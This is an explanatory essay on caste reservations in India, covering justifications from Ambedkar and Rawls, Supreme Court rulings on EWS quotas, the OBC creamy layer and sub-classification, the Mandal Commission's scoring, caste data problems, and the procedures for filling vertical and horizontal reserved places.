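The explanatory notes to this draft are mostly about power and safety. Ambedkar wrote that Untouchables in the villages were landless labourers who depended on Hindus for work, and that the police and magistrates took the Hindu side in any quarrel. He accused Indian nationalists of inventing a "Divine Right of the Majority" to rule minorities as it wished. *A Scheme of Political Safeguards for the Protection of the Depressed Classes*, which he wrote with Srinivasan in 1930, took a similar position and listed the terms on which these classes would consent to majority rule. On this argument, reserved posts are a condition of legitimate government, because people should not have to live under officials drawn entirely from the groups that oppress them. This is closest to Galanter's protective justification. It is very different from Anderson's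 integration, since Ambedkar also wanted separate villages and separate electorates.

In his speech of 30 November 1948, Ambedkar sought a compromise (Constituent Assembly of India, 1948). Some members wanted every qualified citizen to be free to compete for every post, and some concluded that there should be no reservations at all. Others insisted on an entry for communities that had been kept outside the administration, which one or a few communities had controlled "for historical reasons". Ambedkar said that if 70% of posts were reserved, nobody could regard competition for the other 30% as equality of opportunity. He argued that reservations therefore had to be confined to "a minority of seats", and that the draft included the word "backward" to keep the exception from overriding the rule of equal opportunity.

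That limit is hard to reconcile with a purely reparative reading, because the size of a debt doesn't depend on how much the debtor wants to keep. It makes sense if reservations are one legitimate claim among several. A defender of repair could answer that creditors in a bankruptcy also receive only part of what they are owed, but Ambedkar did not make that argument. The general language of the debates doesn't settle what kind of justice the drafters had in mind either. Bajpai's *Minority Rights in the Indian Constituent Assembly Debates, 1946-1949* shows that supporters and opponents of minority provisions used the same vocabulary of equality, justice, democracy and national unity.

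### A Rawlsian defence of reservations

Rawls proposed that a just society first guarantees everyone equal basic liberties. It then permits social and economic inequalities only on two conditions. The first, fair equality of opportunity, requires that people with the same talent and willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into. The second, the difference principle, requires that the remaining inequalities work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off.

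*Rawls' Principles of Justice; Equity, and the Justification of Reservation in India* defends reservations with the difference principle. In an invented example, the worst-off group can expect an annual income of 100,000 rupees under open competition, and the best-off 500,000. A 25% quota changes these figures to 130,000 and 450,000. A 60% quota damages public services, and the figures fall to 120,000 and 380,000. The difference principle favours the 25% quota because the worst-off do best under it.

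The paper also warns that excessive reservations could limit opportunities for more privileged groups. But under the difference principle, losses to the best-off matter only if they also hurt the worst-off, so those losses are not what rules out the 60% quota in the example. An objection on behalf of the privileged would have to rely on fair equality of opportunity, which Rawls gave priority over the difference principle.

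That principle also provides the better argument *for* reservations. If two children are equally talented and hard-working, but one goes to a school without teachers, that child's examination marks will understate what they could have done. A reserved place partly corrects the error. Ambedkar made nearly the same point about social inheritance 35 years before Rawls published his book, which further weakens the contrast between them.

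Rawls would presumably have wanted the state to fix schools before reserving places. His principles describe a society in which people generally comply with just rules, and he treated compensatory justice as a separate part of the theory, which he set aside. The difference principle also identifies the worst-off mainly by income and wealth, not caste. Taken alone, it would favour a poor Brahmin over a prosperous Dalit. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled on whether the Constitution allowed a reservation based on poverty.

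### The court case over a quota for the poor

The EWS quota rests on a 2019 constitutional amendment that excludes the classes that already had reservations, however poor their members are. The challengers argued that poverty alone could not justify a reservation, that the exclusion was discriminatory and that the new quota broke the 50% cap. The Supreme Court of India rejected the challenge by three votes to two in *Janhit Abhiyan v. Union of India* (2022). The court was deciding a narrower question than whether the quota was fair, because it can strike down an amendment only if the amendment damages the Constitution's "basic structure", the core features that Parliament may not destroy.

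Justice Maheshwari, in the majority, saw the EWS quota as part of the effort to eradicate poverty, and held that one disadvantaged section should not seek to deny help to another. He described both the old and new quotas as "compensatory discrimination" and reasoned that every such measure works by excluding people outside its target group. Since poor members of the general category cannot compete for SC places, he argued, SCs have no grounds to complain that they cannot compete for EWS places. He thought letting them do so would give them an excessive advantage.

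In *Janhit Abhiyan v. Union of India*, Bhat dissented for himself and the chief justice. He agreed that the state could reserve places for the poor, but said it could not exclude the SCs, STs and OBCs. Their existing reservations were "reparative", he wrote, whereas the poor of the forward castes had never faced systematic discrimination. He cited a government commission's finding that 48% of STs, 38% of SCs and 33% of OBCs were among the poorest. If a tribal girl and a forward-caste girl were equally poor, the amendment would deny help to the tribal girl because of her community.

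Both judges used the word "compensatory", which can mean offsetting a disadvantage that nobody caused, as glasses do for weak eyesight, or making up for an injury that somebody inflicted, as damages do. Maheshwari's reasoning requires only the first meaning. If all quotas offset disadvantages, it is reasonable to allow each person only one. But it is then harder to explain why the older quotas should not also be reassigned as poverty shifts from group to group.

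Bhat's conclusion follows more easily if the older quotas are compensation for past wrongs. An injured worker who receives compensation but is still poor keeps her right to food rations. Likewise, if the quotas repay the Scheduled Castes for untouchability, their poorest members still have a claim to a share of what the state gives the poor.

The government told the court that the new quota affected the excluded groups only marginally. Counting open places, OBC applicants had been able to compete for about 77% of central places and could now compete for 67%. By the same arithmetic, the figure for SCs fell from 65.5% to 55.5%. It stayed at 50.5% for poor applicants in the general category, who lost 10 points of open places but gained a 10% quota.

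Bhat did not consistently treat reservations as reparative either. He wrote that castes are merely a convenient way of identifying backward communities whose individual members should benefit. He also accepted that reservations were no longer necessary for the "creamy layer", the better-off members of the OBCs, whereas under a strict theory of repair a victim would keep her claim even if she had since done well.

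Both sides appealed to substantive equality. Bhat quoted a 1960s dissent in which Justice Subba Rao compared open competition to a race between a first-class racehorse and an ordinary horse. If both start from the same line, the ordinary horse has an equal opportunity only in theory, and a handicap turns the race from a farce into a real contest. Maheshwari could accept this argument and add that poverty also puts people at a disadvantage. They disagreed about whether the cause of a disadvantage matters.

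### Three imaginary cases

A hypothetical caste of leatherworkers, whom other Hindus once barred from wells and schools, has since built a successful shoe industry and now earns more than the local Brahmins. If reservations exist to even out incomes, this caste no longer needs one. If they exist to repair wrongs, it still has a claim, because its members recovered through their own efforts, and a man who replaces a stolen bicycle with his own money is still owed for the bicycle. The right remedy might be an apology or money instead of college places. If landlords still refuse to rent to its members, they also have a claim to protection.

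A poor family might belong to a dominant caste, whose members own most of the land in a district and control its politics. The family might have lost its fields, and the eldest child might have left school to work. On a distributive view, its claim is as good as that of any equally poor family, but its caste gives it no claim to repair. It may not need a quota either. Bhat quoted an earlier judge, P. B. Sawant, who observed that poor members of the higher castes keep their social superiority over the lower castes, so economic help alone may enable them to compete. A scholarship would address the poverty that took the child out of school.

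Finally, suppose a community flees a flood abroad, settles in India and gains citizenship. Its members are poor and badly educated, but nobody in India has wronged them, so they have a strong distributive claim and no reparative one. If employers begin to turn them away, they will also have a claim to protection, even though the discrimination is recent.

| Reason for the reservation | Wronged caste that is now rich | Poor family of a dominant caste | Poor newcomers |
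|---|---|---|---|
| Fairer distribution of income | No | Yes | Yes |
| Repair of past wrongs | Yes, if nobody has repaired them | No | No |
| Protection against present discrimination | Only if discrimination continues | No | Only if they face it |

Indian law does not follow any one theory of justice. Central rules exclude better-off OBCs from the OBC quota, which fits a distributive view, but they do not exclude better-off SCs from the SC quota. The EWS quota is open to poor dominant-caste families but excludes equally poor Dalit families, which is inconsistent with both a purely distributive and a purely reparative theory.

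If a newly arrived group had the same marks, incomes and graduation rates as a Dalit community, demographic parity and equal opportunity would treat the two groups alike. A designer who thinks reservations are distributive should accept this, but one who thinks they are reparative has to give the system a list of wronged groups, because data on present performance cannot show which groups were wronged.

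### Objections to repair across generations

The non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), challenges the claim that descendants have suffered a loss. We normally measure harm by comparing how someone is with how she would have been without the wrong. But a different history would have led different people to meet and have children. Caste makes this problem especially serious because it determined who married whom. Without it, hardly any Dalit now alive would have been born, so there is no better life that a particular Dalit student would otherwise have had.

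The American philosopher George Sher suggested getting round this problem by looking for wrongs that occurred after the person came into existence. When the student was five, the state still had not repaired what earlier generations had done to her parents, and that failure harmed her because she grew up poor as a result. Sher's reply works well for caste because untouchability did not end with the Constitution. Bhat cited police figures of 50,900 recorded crimes against members of the Scheduled Castes in 2021, up from 45,961 in 2019. Some of the increase may reflect better reporting, but the figures make it hard to argue that caste oppression harmed only past generations.

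The victim could also be the caste itself rather than the individual. A caste exists before and after any particular member, and the law already lists the castes concerned. This view avoids the non-identity problem, but it gives people a reason to preserve castes, which Ambedkar wanted to abolish.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron raised a different objection in "Superseding Historic Injustice" (1992). He imagined two groups in a dry region, each with its own waterhole. One group forces the other to share its waterhole, which is unjust because the intruders have enough water of their own. Then every waterhole except the shared one dries up, and justice now entitles the intruders to share it. On Waldron's argument, changed circumstances can make an arrangement just even if it began as an injustice, so courts should not automatically restore what people held centuries ago.

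This is a serious objection to handing back land. It is weaker against reservations, because they do not restore an earlier state of affairs and because no change in circumstances has made it fair for Brahmins to hold more than their share of senior posts. But this reply relies on the unfairness of *present* shares, which a distributive theorist would object to whatever their history. The history explains how the inequality arose and why it is likely to last, but it adds less to the case for reservations than talk of repayment suggests.

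The most common complaint is that reservations burden people who did not cause the harm. An 18-year-old who misses a college place did not create untouchability, and may be poor herself. *Corrective Racial Justice*, an American law article, argues that society as a whole caused the harm of racial injustice and so has the duty to remedy it. Citizens do inherit public obligations. For example, they pay interest on bonds that their governments issued before they were born, without this implying that they did anything wrong.

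However, the burden of a reservation falls on applicants near the cutoff rather than on society as a whole. In the example of the college with 180 places, 27 of them reserved for SCs, the 180 highest-scoring applicants would get in if there were no reservation. With the reservation, the top 153 fill the open places, and those ranked from 154 to 180 lose theirs unless they are SCs themselves. The top applicants, who have often had the best schooling and may owe the most to their families' position, give up nothing.

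A government can shift the burden of reservations by adding places. When Parliament extended the OBC quota to central colleges in 2006, the law required them to expand so that the number of unreserved places would not fall. A college with 100 places had previously left 77.5 unreserved. With 49.5% of places now reserved, it needed about 153 places to keep the same number unreserved. Taxpayers, including Dalits, then bore most of the burden instead of the applicants who would otherwise have just missed a place.

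## Who qualifies for a reserved place

An automated system can apply a reservation only if it has data on which applicants belong to the reserved group. The formulas for demographic parity and equal opportunity represent group membership as a variable, A, which researchers usually read from a column in a dataset. In India, membership of a reserved category is a legal status. Governments decide which castes and tribes to list, and local officials issue certificates to people who can show that they belong to one.

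### Lists and certificates

The lists of eligible castes differ between states. Dhobis, traditionally washermen, are a Scheduled Caste (SC) in Uttar Pradesh and an Other Backward Class (OBC) in Maharashtra. A Dhobi who moves between the two states cannot normally claim an SC place in the new state's own jobs. Only Hindus, Sikhs and Buddhists can belong to a Scheduled Caste. Most states have two OBC lists, one for central jobs and colleges and one for the state's own, and some castes appear on only one.

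Status also depends on the date. In *Union of India and Others versus Rohith Nathan and Another, Etc* (2026), the Supreme Court of India described the rules for the 2016 civil services examination, which recruits India's senior officials. Candidates needed a certificate in a prescribed format, and the rules used their OBC status on the closing date for applications. An entry that is correct in one application can therefore be wrong in the same person's application a year later.

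Some families cannot prove a status they are entitled to. Maharashtra, for example, asks SC families for evidence that they lived in the state by August 1950, which is hard to provide if their grandparents were nomads. Other families belong to communities that no government has listed. In 2017 a national commission on nomadic and formerly "criminal" tribes counted 269 communities that were not on the SC, ST or OBC lists.

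### The Mandal Commission's score

Untouchability was the main test for listing a Scheduled Caste, but there was no equally clear test for OBCs. Hasan (2022), in *Other Backward Classes and the politics of reservations in India*, describes them as a residual category, mostly peasant and farming communities that lacked education and access to public institutions. The Mandal Commission therefore had to define backwardness, and used a score to do so.

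The Mandal Commission compared each caste with its state's average on 11 indicators. Each social indicator was worth three points, each educational indicator two and each economic indicator one. A caste got all of an indicator's points if it met the indicator and none otherwise. A caste that scored at least 11 of the 22 possible points counted as backward. The table shows the scores for an invented caste of stonecutters.

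| Indicator | Do the stonecutters meet it? | Points |
|---|---|---|
| **Social** | | |
| Other people consider the caste backward | Yes | 3 |
| The caste depends mainly on manual labour | Yes | 3 |
| Marriage before 17 is well above the state average | No | 0 |
| Women's participation in work is at least 25% above average | No | 0 |
| **Educational** | | |
| The share of children aged 5–15 who never attended school is at least 25% above average | Yes | 2 |
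| The school drop-out rate is at least 25% above average | No | 0 |
| The share who passed the school-leaving examination is at least 25% below average | Yes | 2 |
| **Economic** | | |
| Family assets are at least 25% below average | Yes | 1 |
| The share living in makeshift houses is at least 25% above average | No | 0 |
| Over half of households are more than half a kilometre from drinking water | No | 0 |
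| The share with loans for everyday consumption is at least 25% above average | No | 0 |
| **Total** | | **11** |

Suppose 20% of people in the state have passed the school-leaving examination, and 15% of stonecutters have. The stonecutters' rate is exactly 25% below the state average, so they only just qualify. At 16%, they would lose two points and no longer qualify.

Whether a caste qualifies depends as much on the weights as on the data. The stonecutters meet five of the 11 indicators, so they would fall short of half the points if every indicator counted equally. The four social indicators add up to 12 points, which is enough for listing even if a caste is rich and well educated. The educational and economic indicators add up to only ten, so even the poorest and least schooled caste in a state would not qualify unless it met at least one social indicator. In practice such a caste would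 almost certainly depend on manual labour and so meet one, but the weights reflect the commission's assumption that low social standing causes the other disadvantages and is what a reservation should address.

Some of the indicators are questionable. The commission treated a high rate of women's work as a sign of backwardness, presumably because high-status families kept women at home. A caste would therefore have scored points toward backwardness if its daughters had become teachers. And because the commission compared each caste with the state average, a caste with the same schools and incomes on both sides of a state border could qualify on only one side.

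The Mandal Commission identified 3,743 backward castes and communities using the score, existing state lists, and what its members had learned on tour. When the central government drew up its first OBC list in 1993, it started with castes that appeared both in the commission's report and on their state's own list. A designer who recalculated the score from newer data would get a ranking of castes with no legal force.

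### The creamy layer

A caste's average is a poor guide to any one family's circumstances, and Hasan notes that OBCs range from the richest Indians to the poorest. Kerala addressed this early, after a state commission found that only the rich in certain castes were benefiting from reservations. The state limited reservations to families in those castes with incomes below 10,000 rupees a year, and the Supreme Court upheld the limit in the 1970s. In *Indra Sawhney*, the court required the government to exclude the creamy layer of OBCs across India.

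Under rules the government issued in September 1993, whether an OBC family belongs to the creamy layer depends first on the parents' position, although people often describe the layer as families with incomes above 800,000 rupees a year. The children of an officer recruited directly into Group A, the top grade of the civil service, are in the creamy layer whatever the officer earns, while the children of Group C clerks are not, even if long service has raised their parents' pay well above the limit. The income test covers other families and other kinds of income, such as business profits, but not salaries or farm income. It places a family in the creamy layer if its income exceeds the limit for three years in a row.

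The government was supposed to decide which jobs in state-owned companies, banks and private firms were equivalent to which government grades, but for many jobs it never did. In 2004 it issued a "clarification" letter under which officials instead counted the salaries of parents in those jobs in the income test.

Ibson Shah, who passed the civil services examination in 2016 and 2017, was one of the candidates who challenged this practice. His father had been a Group C clerk in the Kerala government, and his mother had joined a state-owned finance company as a junior assistant. Her salary exceeded the limit, then 600,000 rupees, for three years, so officials put her son in the creamy layer. If she had earned the same salary as a clerk in a government office, they would not have counted it.

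On 11 March 2026 the Supreme Court of India decided for Shah and the other candidates. It held that a letter could not alter the 1993 rules, that salary alone could not put a family in the creamy layer, and that treating the children of company employees worse than those of comparable government servants was "hostile discrimination". It told the government to create extra posts where necessary so that no one else would lose a job when the mistake was corrected.

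The ruling bases the creamy layer mainly on status rather than income, which is consistent with Mandal's weights. Rohith Nathan, after whom the case is named, is the son of an employee of HCL Technologies, a large private firm, whose salary was above the limit. But until someone decides which government grade such a job corresponds to, a highly paid executive's child may qualify for an OBC place. Ranjan (2026), in *Why SC order on OBC creamy layer has rollout issues*, reports that the government raised this concern. The government had also argued in court that every post given to an ineligible candidate deprives an eligible OBC candidate of one. According to the legal news site Verdictum, the judges recognised that careless rules could either let advanced families keep claiming reservations or shut out families that were still backward.

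### The order of November 2026

The government went back to the court to limit the ruling's effects. The results of the 2025 civil services examination had come out on 6 March, five days before the judgment, and the government wanted to assign the 958 successful candidates to services under the old criteria, according to *SC to form special bench on OBC creamy-layer rules for CSE 2025* (Arora, 2026). *Union Of India vs Rohith Nathan And Anr Etc* (Narasimha, 2026), the order of 6 November, records the government's warning that reopening past decisions could affect 370,000 OBC vacancies filled over ten years. The government also asked for two years to work out which posts were equivalent.

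The judges refused to restrict the ruling to future examinations, but they also protected selections that were already complete. *SC reaffirms stand on OBC creamy layer criteria, says no prospective application* (The New Indian Express, 2026) quotes them as writing that the candidates' benefit would not by itself harm anyone else's seniority or require "the reopening of selections or appointments already concluded". Two other headlines gave opposite impressions of the order, though each described part of it. Hindustan Times ran *March 11 OBC creamy layer quota order would not apply retrospectively* (2026), while Webindia123 ran a news agency report under the headline *SC rejects Centre's plea to apply OBC creamy layer ruling only prospectively* (2026).

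| Who is affected | Effect of the order |
|---|---|
| Candidates who were parties to the case | They get OBC status and the posts that follow from it |
| Successful candidates from 2025 still awaiting a service | The March ruling applies |
| Other people with similar claims already pending | Courts or officials decide each claim on its merits, using the March interpretation |
| People already appointed | They keep their posts, seniority and promotions |

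The row on the 2025 candidates comes from IANS's *Parents' salary income cannot determine OBC creamy layer status, reiterates SC* (2026), which quotes the judges' reason that the allocation of services was still pending. The court gave the government two more months to comply but set no deadline for the work on equivalent posts. So software that checks creamy-layer status today must follow a binding rule without some of the data needed to apply it.

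### Dividing the Scheduled Castes

The creamy layer rule excludes well-off families from a group. A state can also direct places to those who need them more by dividing the group. Suppose a state reserves 20 places at a college for SCs, and two castes, P and Q, each make up half of its SC population. P's members have had decent schools for three generations, while most of Q's adults clean streets and sewers. When the college fills the 20 places by marks, P gets 17 and Q gets three. If the state sets aside ten places for each caste, seven applicants from P lose their places to seven from Q with lower marks.

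In 2004 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not divide the Scheduled Castes (SCs) into subgroups for reservation, because they form a single class. It reversed this by six votes to one in *State of Punjab v. Davinder Singh* (2024), a case about a Punjab law that offered half of the SC vacancies first to two groups, Balmikis and Mazhabi Sikhs. The majority held that a state may divide the Scheduled Castes if it has evidence that some of them are less well represented, but it may not give one subgroup all the places. Justice Bela Trivedi dissented because the Constitution allows only Parliament to change the list of Scheduled Castes, and she thought that splitting the quota amounted to changing it. Four of the majority judges also favoured excluding the "creamy layer", or better-off members, of the SCs and Scheduled Tribes, although that was not the question in the case. The central government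 said within days that it would not exclude them.

Several states acted quickly. In late 2024 Haryana set aside half of its SC quota for 36 castes that it classed as deprived, with any unfilled places going to the other SCs. In April 2025 Telangana split its 15% quota among three groups:

| Telangana group | Share of SC population | Share of all places | Share of SC places |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: 15 most disadvantaged castes | 3.3% | 1% | 6.7% |
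| II: 18 castes | 62.7% | 9% | 60.0% |
| III: 26 castes | 34.0% | 5% | 33.3% |

Groups II and III get roughly their proportional share, and Group I gets about twice its share. Andhra Pradesh also made three groups, with 1%, 6.5% and 7.5% of places. In Karnataka, a commission recommended five groups, including one for small nomadic castes with 1% of places. The cabinet announced three groups in August 2025 and put the nomadic castes in with larger, better-organised ones. The nomadic castes protested that they would win no places.

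Many Dalit organisations oppose sub-classification altogether, arguing that untouchability affects every Scheduled Caste and that dividing Dalits weakens them politically. This argument is strongest if reservations exist to repair that shared wrong or to give Dalits collective power. It is less persuasive if the purpose is to distribute places fairly, because the students from Q in the example gain nothing from the 17 who got in from P.

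A similar problem exists among OBCs. A government commission under the retired judge G. Rohini examined about 130,000 central jobs and college admissions. It found that a quarter of OBC communities had received 97% of them, and that 983 had received none. These figures do not show how unequal the system is, because India has no reliable count of individual OBC castes. If the successful quarter also contains most of the OBC population, its size explains part of the imbalance.

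### Points for individual disadvantage

In 2006, during the dispute over OBC quotas in central colleges, the social scientists Satish Deshpande and Yogendra Yadav suggested replacing the proposed quota with points. A college would give each applicant a score for academic merit and another for social disadvantage, then select on the total. Caste would earn some of the disadvantage points, but so would being a woman, coming from a poor region or having attended a village school. In symbols:

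S = M + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

M is the academic score, each d is a disadvantage, such as having parents who never went to school, and each w is the number of points given for that disadvantage.

In a hypothetical case, two OBC applicants compete for one place. The son of city doctors has 78 marks and gets three points, for a total of 81. A village girl whose parents cannot read has 68 marks and gets 15 points, so she wins with 83. If the place were instead reserved for OBCs, the doctors' son would win by ten marks, provided the creamy layer rules did not exclude him.

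A points system distinguishes between members of the same caste and can account for several disadvantages at once. Its boundaries are also less sharp than those of a list, since a slightly less deprived applicant gets slightly fewer points instead of losing all preference.

A points system does not guarantee excluded groups a share of places. If the best-prepared applicants are more than 15 marks ahead, a maximum bonus of 15 points will admit nobody from these groups, whereas a quota of 27 places will admit 27 people as long as enough are eligible. A college could raise the bonus every year until it admitted the intended share, but it would then in effect be running a quota. Points also require more paperwork, and parents may move a child to a village school for the final year to collect them. They also measure caste discrimination poorly. A prosperous Dalit whom landlords turn away may earn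 few points because income records don't show that disadvantage.

Somebody still has to choose the weights. Deshpande and Yadav wanted evidence to guide that choice, which improves on Mandal's round numbers. Researchers can measure how much attending a village school lowers marks on average, but that measurement doesn't determine how much of the loss a college should make up.

### Counting castes

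There is no recent census count of OBCs, so estimates of their share of the population range from 25% to 52%, as Hasan reports. The National Commission for Backward Classes lists the castes but has no population figures for them.

The delayed census should narrow this range, because in April 2025 the government agreed to record everyone's caste in it. This is difficult to do. In a separate national survey in 2011, enumerators wrote down whatever people called their caste, and the government later told the Supreme Court that they had collected more than 4.6 million names, compared with 4,147 castes in the 1931 census. People had given clan names, surnames and different spellings of the same caste. The government never released the caste results. Even with better forms, officials will have to match the answers to the legal lists, and people have reasons to choose their answers carefully. Before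 Karnataka's 2025 survey, caste associations told their members what to write.

Telangana has gone further than most states. Its survey in late 2024 covered about 35 million people, some 97% of households, and classed 56% of the population as Backward Classes, the state's equivalent of OBCs. Opposition politicians said the figure was too low. An expert group then used the answers to build a backwardness index, which ranks more than 240 castes on about 40 indicators. The index resembles Mandal's score but uses near-complete data, so officials can compare small castes that a sample survey would miss. An index of this kind could give a state the evidence that *Davinder Singh* requires for sub-classification, though the state would still have to decide where to draw the line between groups.

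### Guessing caste and storing it

A company that has no caste certificates cannot reliably infer caste from surnames. Names such as Kumar, Singh and Das are common in many castes. Many people in southern India use an initial or their father's name instead of a family name, and some Dalits have adopted neutral surnames to avoid discrimination. A woman may also take her husband's surname at marriage, although her legal caste status does not change.

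Even a fairly good guess produces many errors. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants are SC, and a program correctly identifies 80% of them but wrongly labels 10% of the other applicants as SC. It would label 160 people correctly and 80 incorrectly as SC, so a third of those it labels SC would have no right to a reserved place. It would also miss 40 SC applicants.

The same program could still help estimate a total if its error rates are known. If p is the true share of SCs, the program labels 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) of people as SC. It labelled 24%, so p is 20%, which is correct. An auditor can use inferred caste this way to check whether a lender rejects SCs more often, but the calculation fails if the error rates among the lender's customers differ from those in the test data. Name-based audits of language models need only a name that people associate with a caste.

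Accurate records also carry risks. In 2023 the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay told students not to ask one another for their entrance examination ranks, because a rank can reveal that someone holds a reserved place. A leaked database of castes would expose far more people, including those who have hidden their caste from employers and neighbours. An earlier draft of India's data protection law classed caste as sensitive personal data, but the law Parliament passed in 2023 has no such category.

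A college can reduce the risk by keeping the certificate with the office that verifies it and passing only "SC" or "not SC" to the selection program. Teachers and interviewers would never see the certificate. In Telangana, however, the program would also need the subgroup, and a subgroup with few castes narrows down a person's caste more than the broad category does.

### What a system designer has to decide

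For a public college or employer, the law settles many of these matters. The designer must use the right list for that state and institution, fix the date on which status counts, and accept a certificate over any prediction from other data. The remaining problems mostly involve uncertainty about a person's status. Nathan sat his examination in 2012, but the Supreme Court did not settle his status until 2026. A system therefore needs to mark disputed claims, keep the information needed to rerun the selection, and correct a mistake without removing someone who was properly appointed.

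A private company that wants to copy reservations is not bound by any list of eligible groups, so it would have to make the choices that commissions, legislatures and courts have argued over for decades. It could adopt the government's categories, including their inconsistencies, or devise a score and defend its weights. It would also have to decide whether it is worse to give a place to a family that no longer needs it or to refuse one to a family that does.

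## How reserved and open places are filled

Once officials have settled who belongs to which category, a public college or employer fills its places by a fixed procedure that a clerk or a computer can carry out from a ranked list. The Supreme Court set out the basic steps in *Indra Sawhney* in 1992. Combining them with separate guarantees for women and disabled people proved much harder, and the court rejected its own first attempt after 25 years.

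### The vertical rule

The reservations for SCs, STs, OBCs and EWS are vertical reservations. *Indra Sawhney* held that SC members who succeed in open competition "will not be counted against the quota reserved for Scheduled Castes". A college can follow this in two steps:

1. Fill the open places with the highest-scoring applicants from all categories.
2. Fill each category's reserved places with its highest-scoring remaining members.

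Sönmez and Yenmez (2021) point out in *Can Economic Theory Be Informative for the Judiciary?* that no other procedure satisfies the judgment's three principles: an applicant never loses a place to a lower-scoring member of the same category, an applicant who wins an open place on merit never counts against the reserved places, and no place stays empty while an eligible applicant wants it.

Suppose seven people apply to a college with five places, two of them reserved for SCs. SC applicants are marked S and general-category applicants G.

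| Applicant | Score | No reservation | Two places set aside for SCs | Minimum of two SCs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 95 | Selected | Open place | Selected |
| S1 | 93 | Selected | Open place | Selected |
| G2 | 90 | Selected | Open place | Selected |
| G3 | 88 | Selected | Rejected | Selected |
| S2 | 80 | Selected | SC place | Selected |
| G4 | 78 | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| S3 | 70 | Rejected | SC place | Rejected |

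Under the vertical rule, S1 wins an open place, so the two SC places go to S2 and S3, and the college admits three SC applicants. A guarantee of at least two SC admissions would have no effect here, because two SC applicants are already among the top five.

If S1 had scored 75, both rules would have given the open places to G1, G2 and G3, and the SC places to S2 and S1. The rules give different results only when members of the group start to win open places. A set-aside then adds reserved places to the open places the group wins, while a minimum guarantee has less and less effect, and eventually none.

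The order of the steps produces this difference. If the college filled the SC places first, S1 and S2 would take them, the open places would go to G1, G2 and G3, and the set-aside would become a minimum guarantee. *Minimalist Market Design* describes how Boston's school system made this mistake. From 1999 the city gave neighbourhood children priority for half the places at each school. From 2005 its software considered these children for the neighbourhood half first. Those with the best lottery numbers got in there, so those left to compete for the other half had worse numbers than their rivals. The results were almost the same as with no neighbourhood priority. The city abandoned the priority in 2013, after economists explained the problem to officials.

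### The 50% ceiling

*Indra Sawhney* also limited how many places a government may reserve. If q is the total number of places and q_SC, q_ST and q_OBC are the numbers reserved for each group, the limit is:

q_SC + q_ST + q_OBC ≤ 0.5q

The judges relied partly on Ambedkar's 1948 speech. The 50% ceiling doesn't require a government to reserve half the places. With five places, the college can reserve two but not three, since three would be 60%.

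The ceiling limits how many places can be reserved, not how many people from reserved groups can be admitted. In the example, SC applicants get three of the five places, which is lawful because only two were reserved. If reserved groups won every open place, they could fill the whole college without breaching the ceiling. A program that stopped admitting SC, ST and OBC applicants once they held half the places would therefore misapply the law.

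The judges allowed exceptions to the ceiling in extraordinary circumstances, such as those of remote areas. In 2022 the majority that upheld the EWS quota reasoned that the ceiling was not inflexible and in any case applied only to the older reservations for backward classes, so central reservations can now total 59.5%.

### Guarantees for women and disabled people

Horizontal reservations cut across the vertical categories. India currently reserves 4% of places nationwide for disabled people, and several states reserve places for women, such as 35% in Bihar and one-third in Gujarat. These are minimum guarantees, so a woman who would have been selected anyway still counts towards the women's minimum.

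Colleges and employers usually apply each guarantee separately within the open places, the SC places and so on. If ten SC places carry a minimum of three women, the three highest-scoring SC women get places, and the other seven go to the highest-scoring remaining SC applicants of either sex. If only two SC women apply, the third place goes to an SC man. Horizontal reservations therefore don't change the number of places for each caste category.

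*Indra Sawhney* said only that officials should make "necessary adjustments" to fit these guarantees in. In *Anil Kumar Gupta v. State of U.P.* (1995), the Supreme Court explained how. A college first filled all its places by the vertical rule. If too few women had won open places, it replaced the lowest-scoring men in those places with women from the general category. A woman from a reserved category could hold an open place only if her score would have won one without the women's guarantee.

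Suppose a college has two open places, one of them guaranteed to a woman, and one SC place with no guarantee for women. The applicants are two general-category men who scored 95 and 92, an SC man who scored 90, an SC woman who scored 85 and a general-category woman who scored 80. Under the vertical rule, the college first gives the open places to the two general-category men and the SC place to the SC man. It then has to replace the man who scored 92 with a woman. Under the 1995 procedure, it had to choose the general-category woman, who scored 80, and reject the SC woman, who scored 85.

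The second woman lost her place because she was an SC member. If she had left her caste off the form, she would have won the open place as the highest-scoring woman eligible for it. But Sönmez and Yenmez document cases in which officials denied such places to women who had not claimed a reservation but whose caste they could infer.

*Minimalist Market Design* suggests that the error came from legal vocabulary. Indian lawyers use "open" and "general" interchangeably, although open places are available to everyone and the general category includes only people outside the reserved groups. A judge who confuses the two could easily conclude that a woman who has not yet won an open place shouldn't be considered for one.

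The book also gives a larger example with 420 places and 900 applicants, whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 within each group. There are 360 open places, at least 150 of them for women, and 60 places for one reserved category, at least 18 of them for women. The lowest successful scores are:

| Group | 1995 procedure | Corrected procedure |
|---|---|---|
| General-category men | 65 | 65 |
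| Reserved-category men | 51 | 51 |
| General-category women | 30 | 50 |
| Reserved-category women | 51 | 41 |

The 1995 procedure required women from the reserved category to score 21 points more than women from the general category. In this example, correcting the procedure transfers 20 places from general-category women to reserved-category women. The total number of women stays at 168, and the change does not affect men.

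### The correction of 2020

High Courts disagreed about the Supreme Court's 1995 procedure. In a 2013 case from Rajasthan, a general-category woman ranked 184th objected that OBC women had taken open places guaranteed to women, although those women all ranked 125th or better. She had a good argument under the 1995 procedure, but the High Court dismissed her case. The courts in Bombay, Uttarakhand and Gujarat also let reserved-category women compete for these places, while those in Allahabad and Madhya Pradesh did not. As of June 2021, Sönmez and Yenmez found 2,067 Supreme Court and High Court cases on horizontal reservations, though not all of them concerned this flaw.

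In *Saurav Yadav v. State of Uttar Pradesh* (2020), the Supreme Court sided with the first group of courts. It accepted that a general-category candidate may lose a reserved place to someone with a lower score, but held that for open places "the converse can never be true". It endorsed, without making compulsory, a procedure that the Gujarat High Court had ordered four months earlier and that Sönmez and Yenmez had proposed in 2019. They call it the two-step minimum guarantee rule:

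1. For the open places, consider all applicants. Choose the highest-scoring members of each horizontal group until its minimum is met or its members run out, then fill the remaining open places by score.
2. Do the same for each reserved category, using its own minimums and those of its members who have not won an open place.

The correction changes only one part of the earlier procedure. Let M stand for the steps that fill a set of places subject to minimums, G for the general-category applicants, and T for the reserved-category applicants whose scores alone would win them open places. The two procedures fill the open places like this:

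1995: M(G ∪ T)

2020: M(all applicants)

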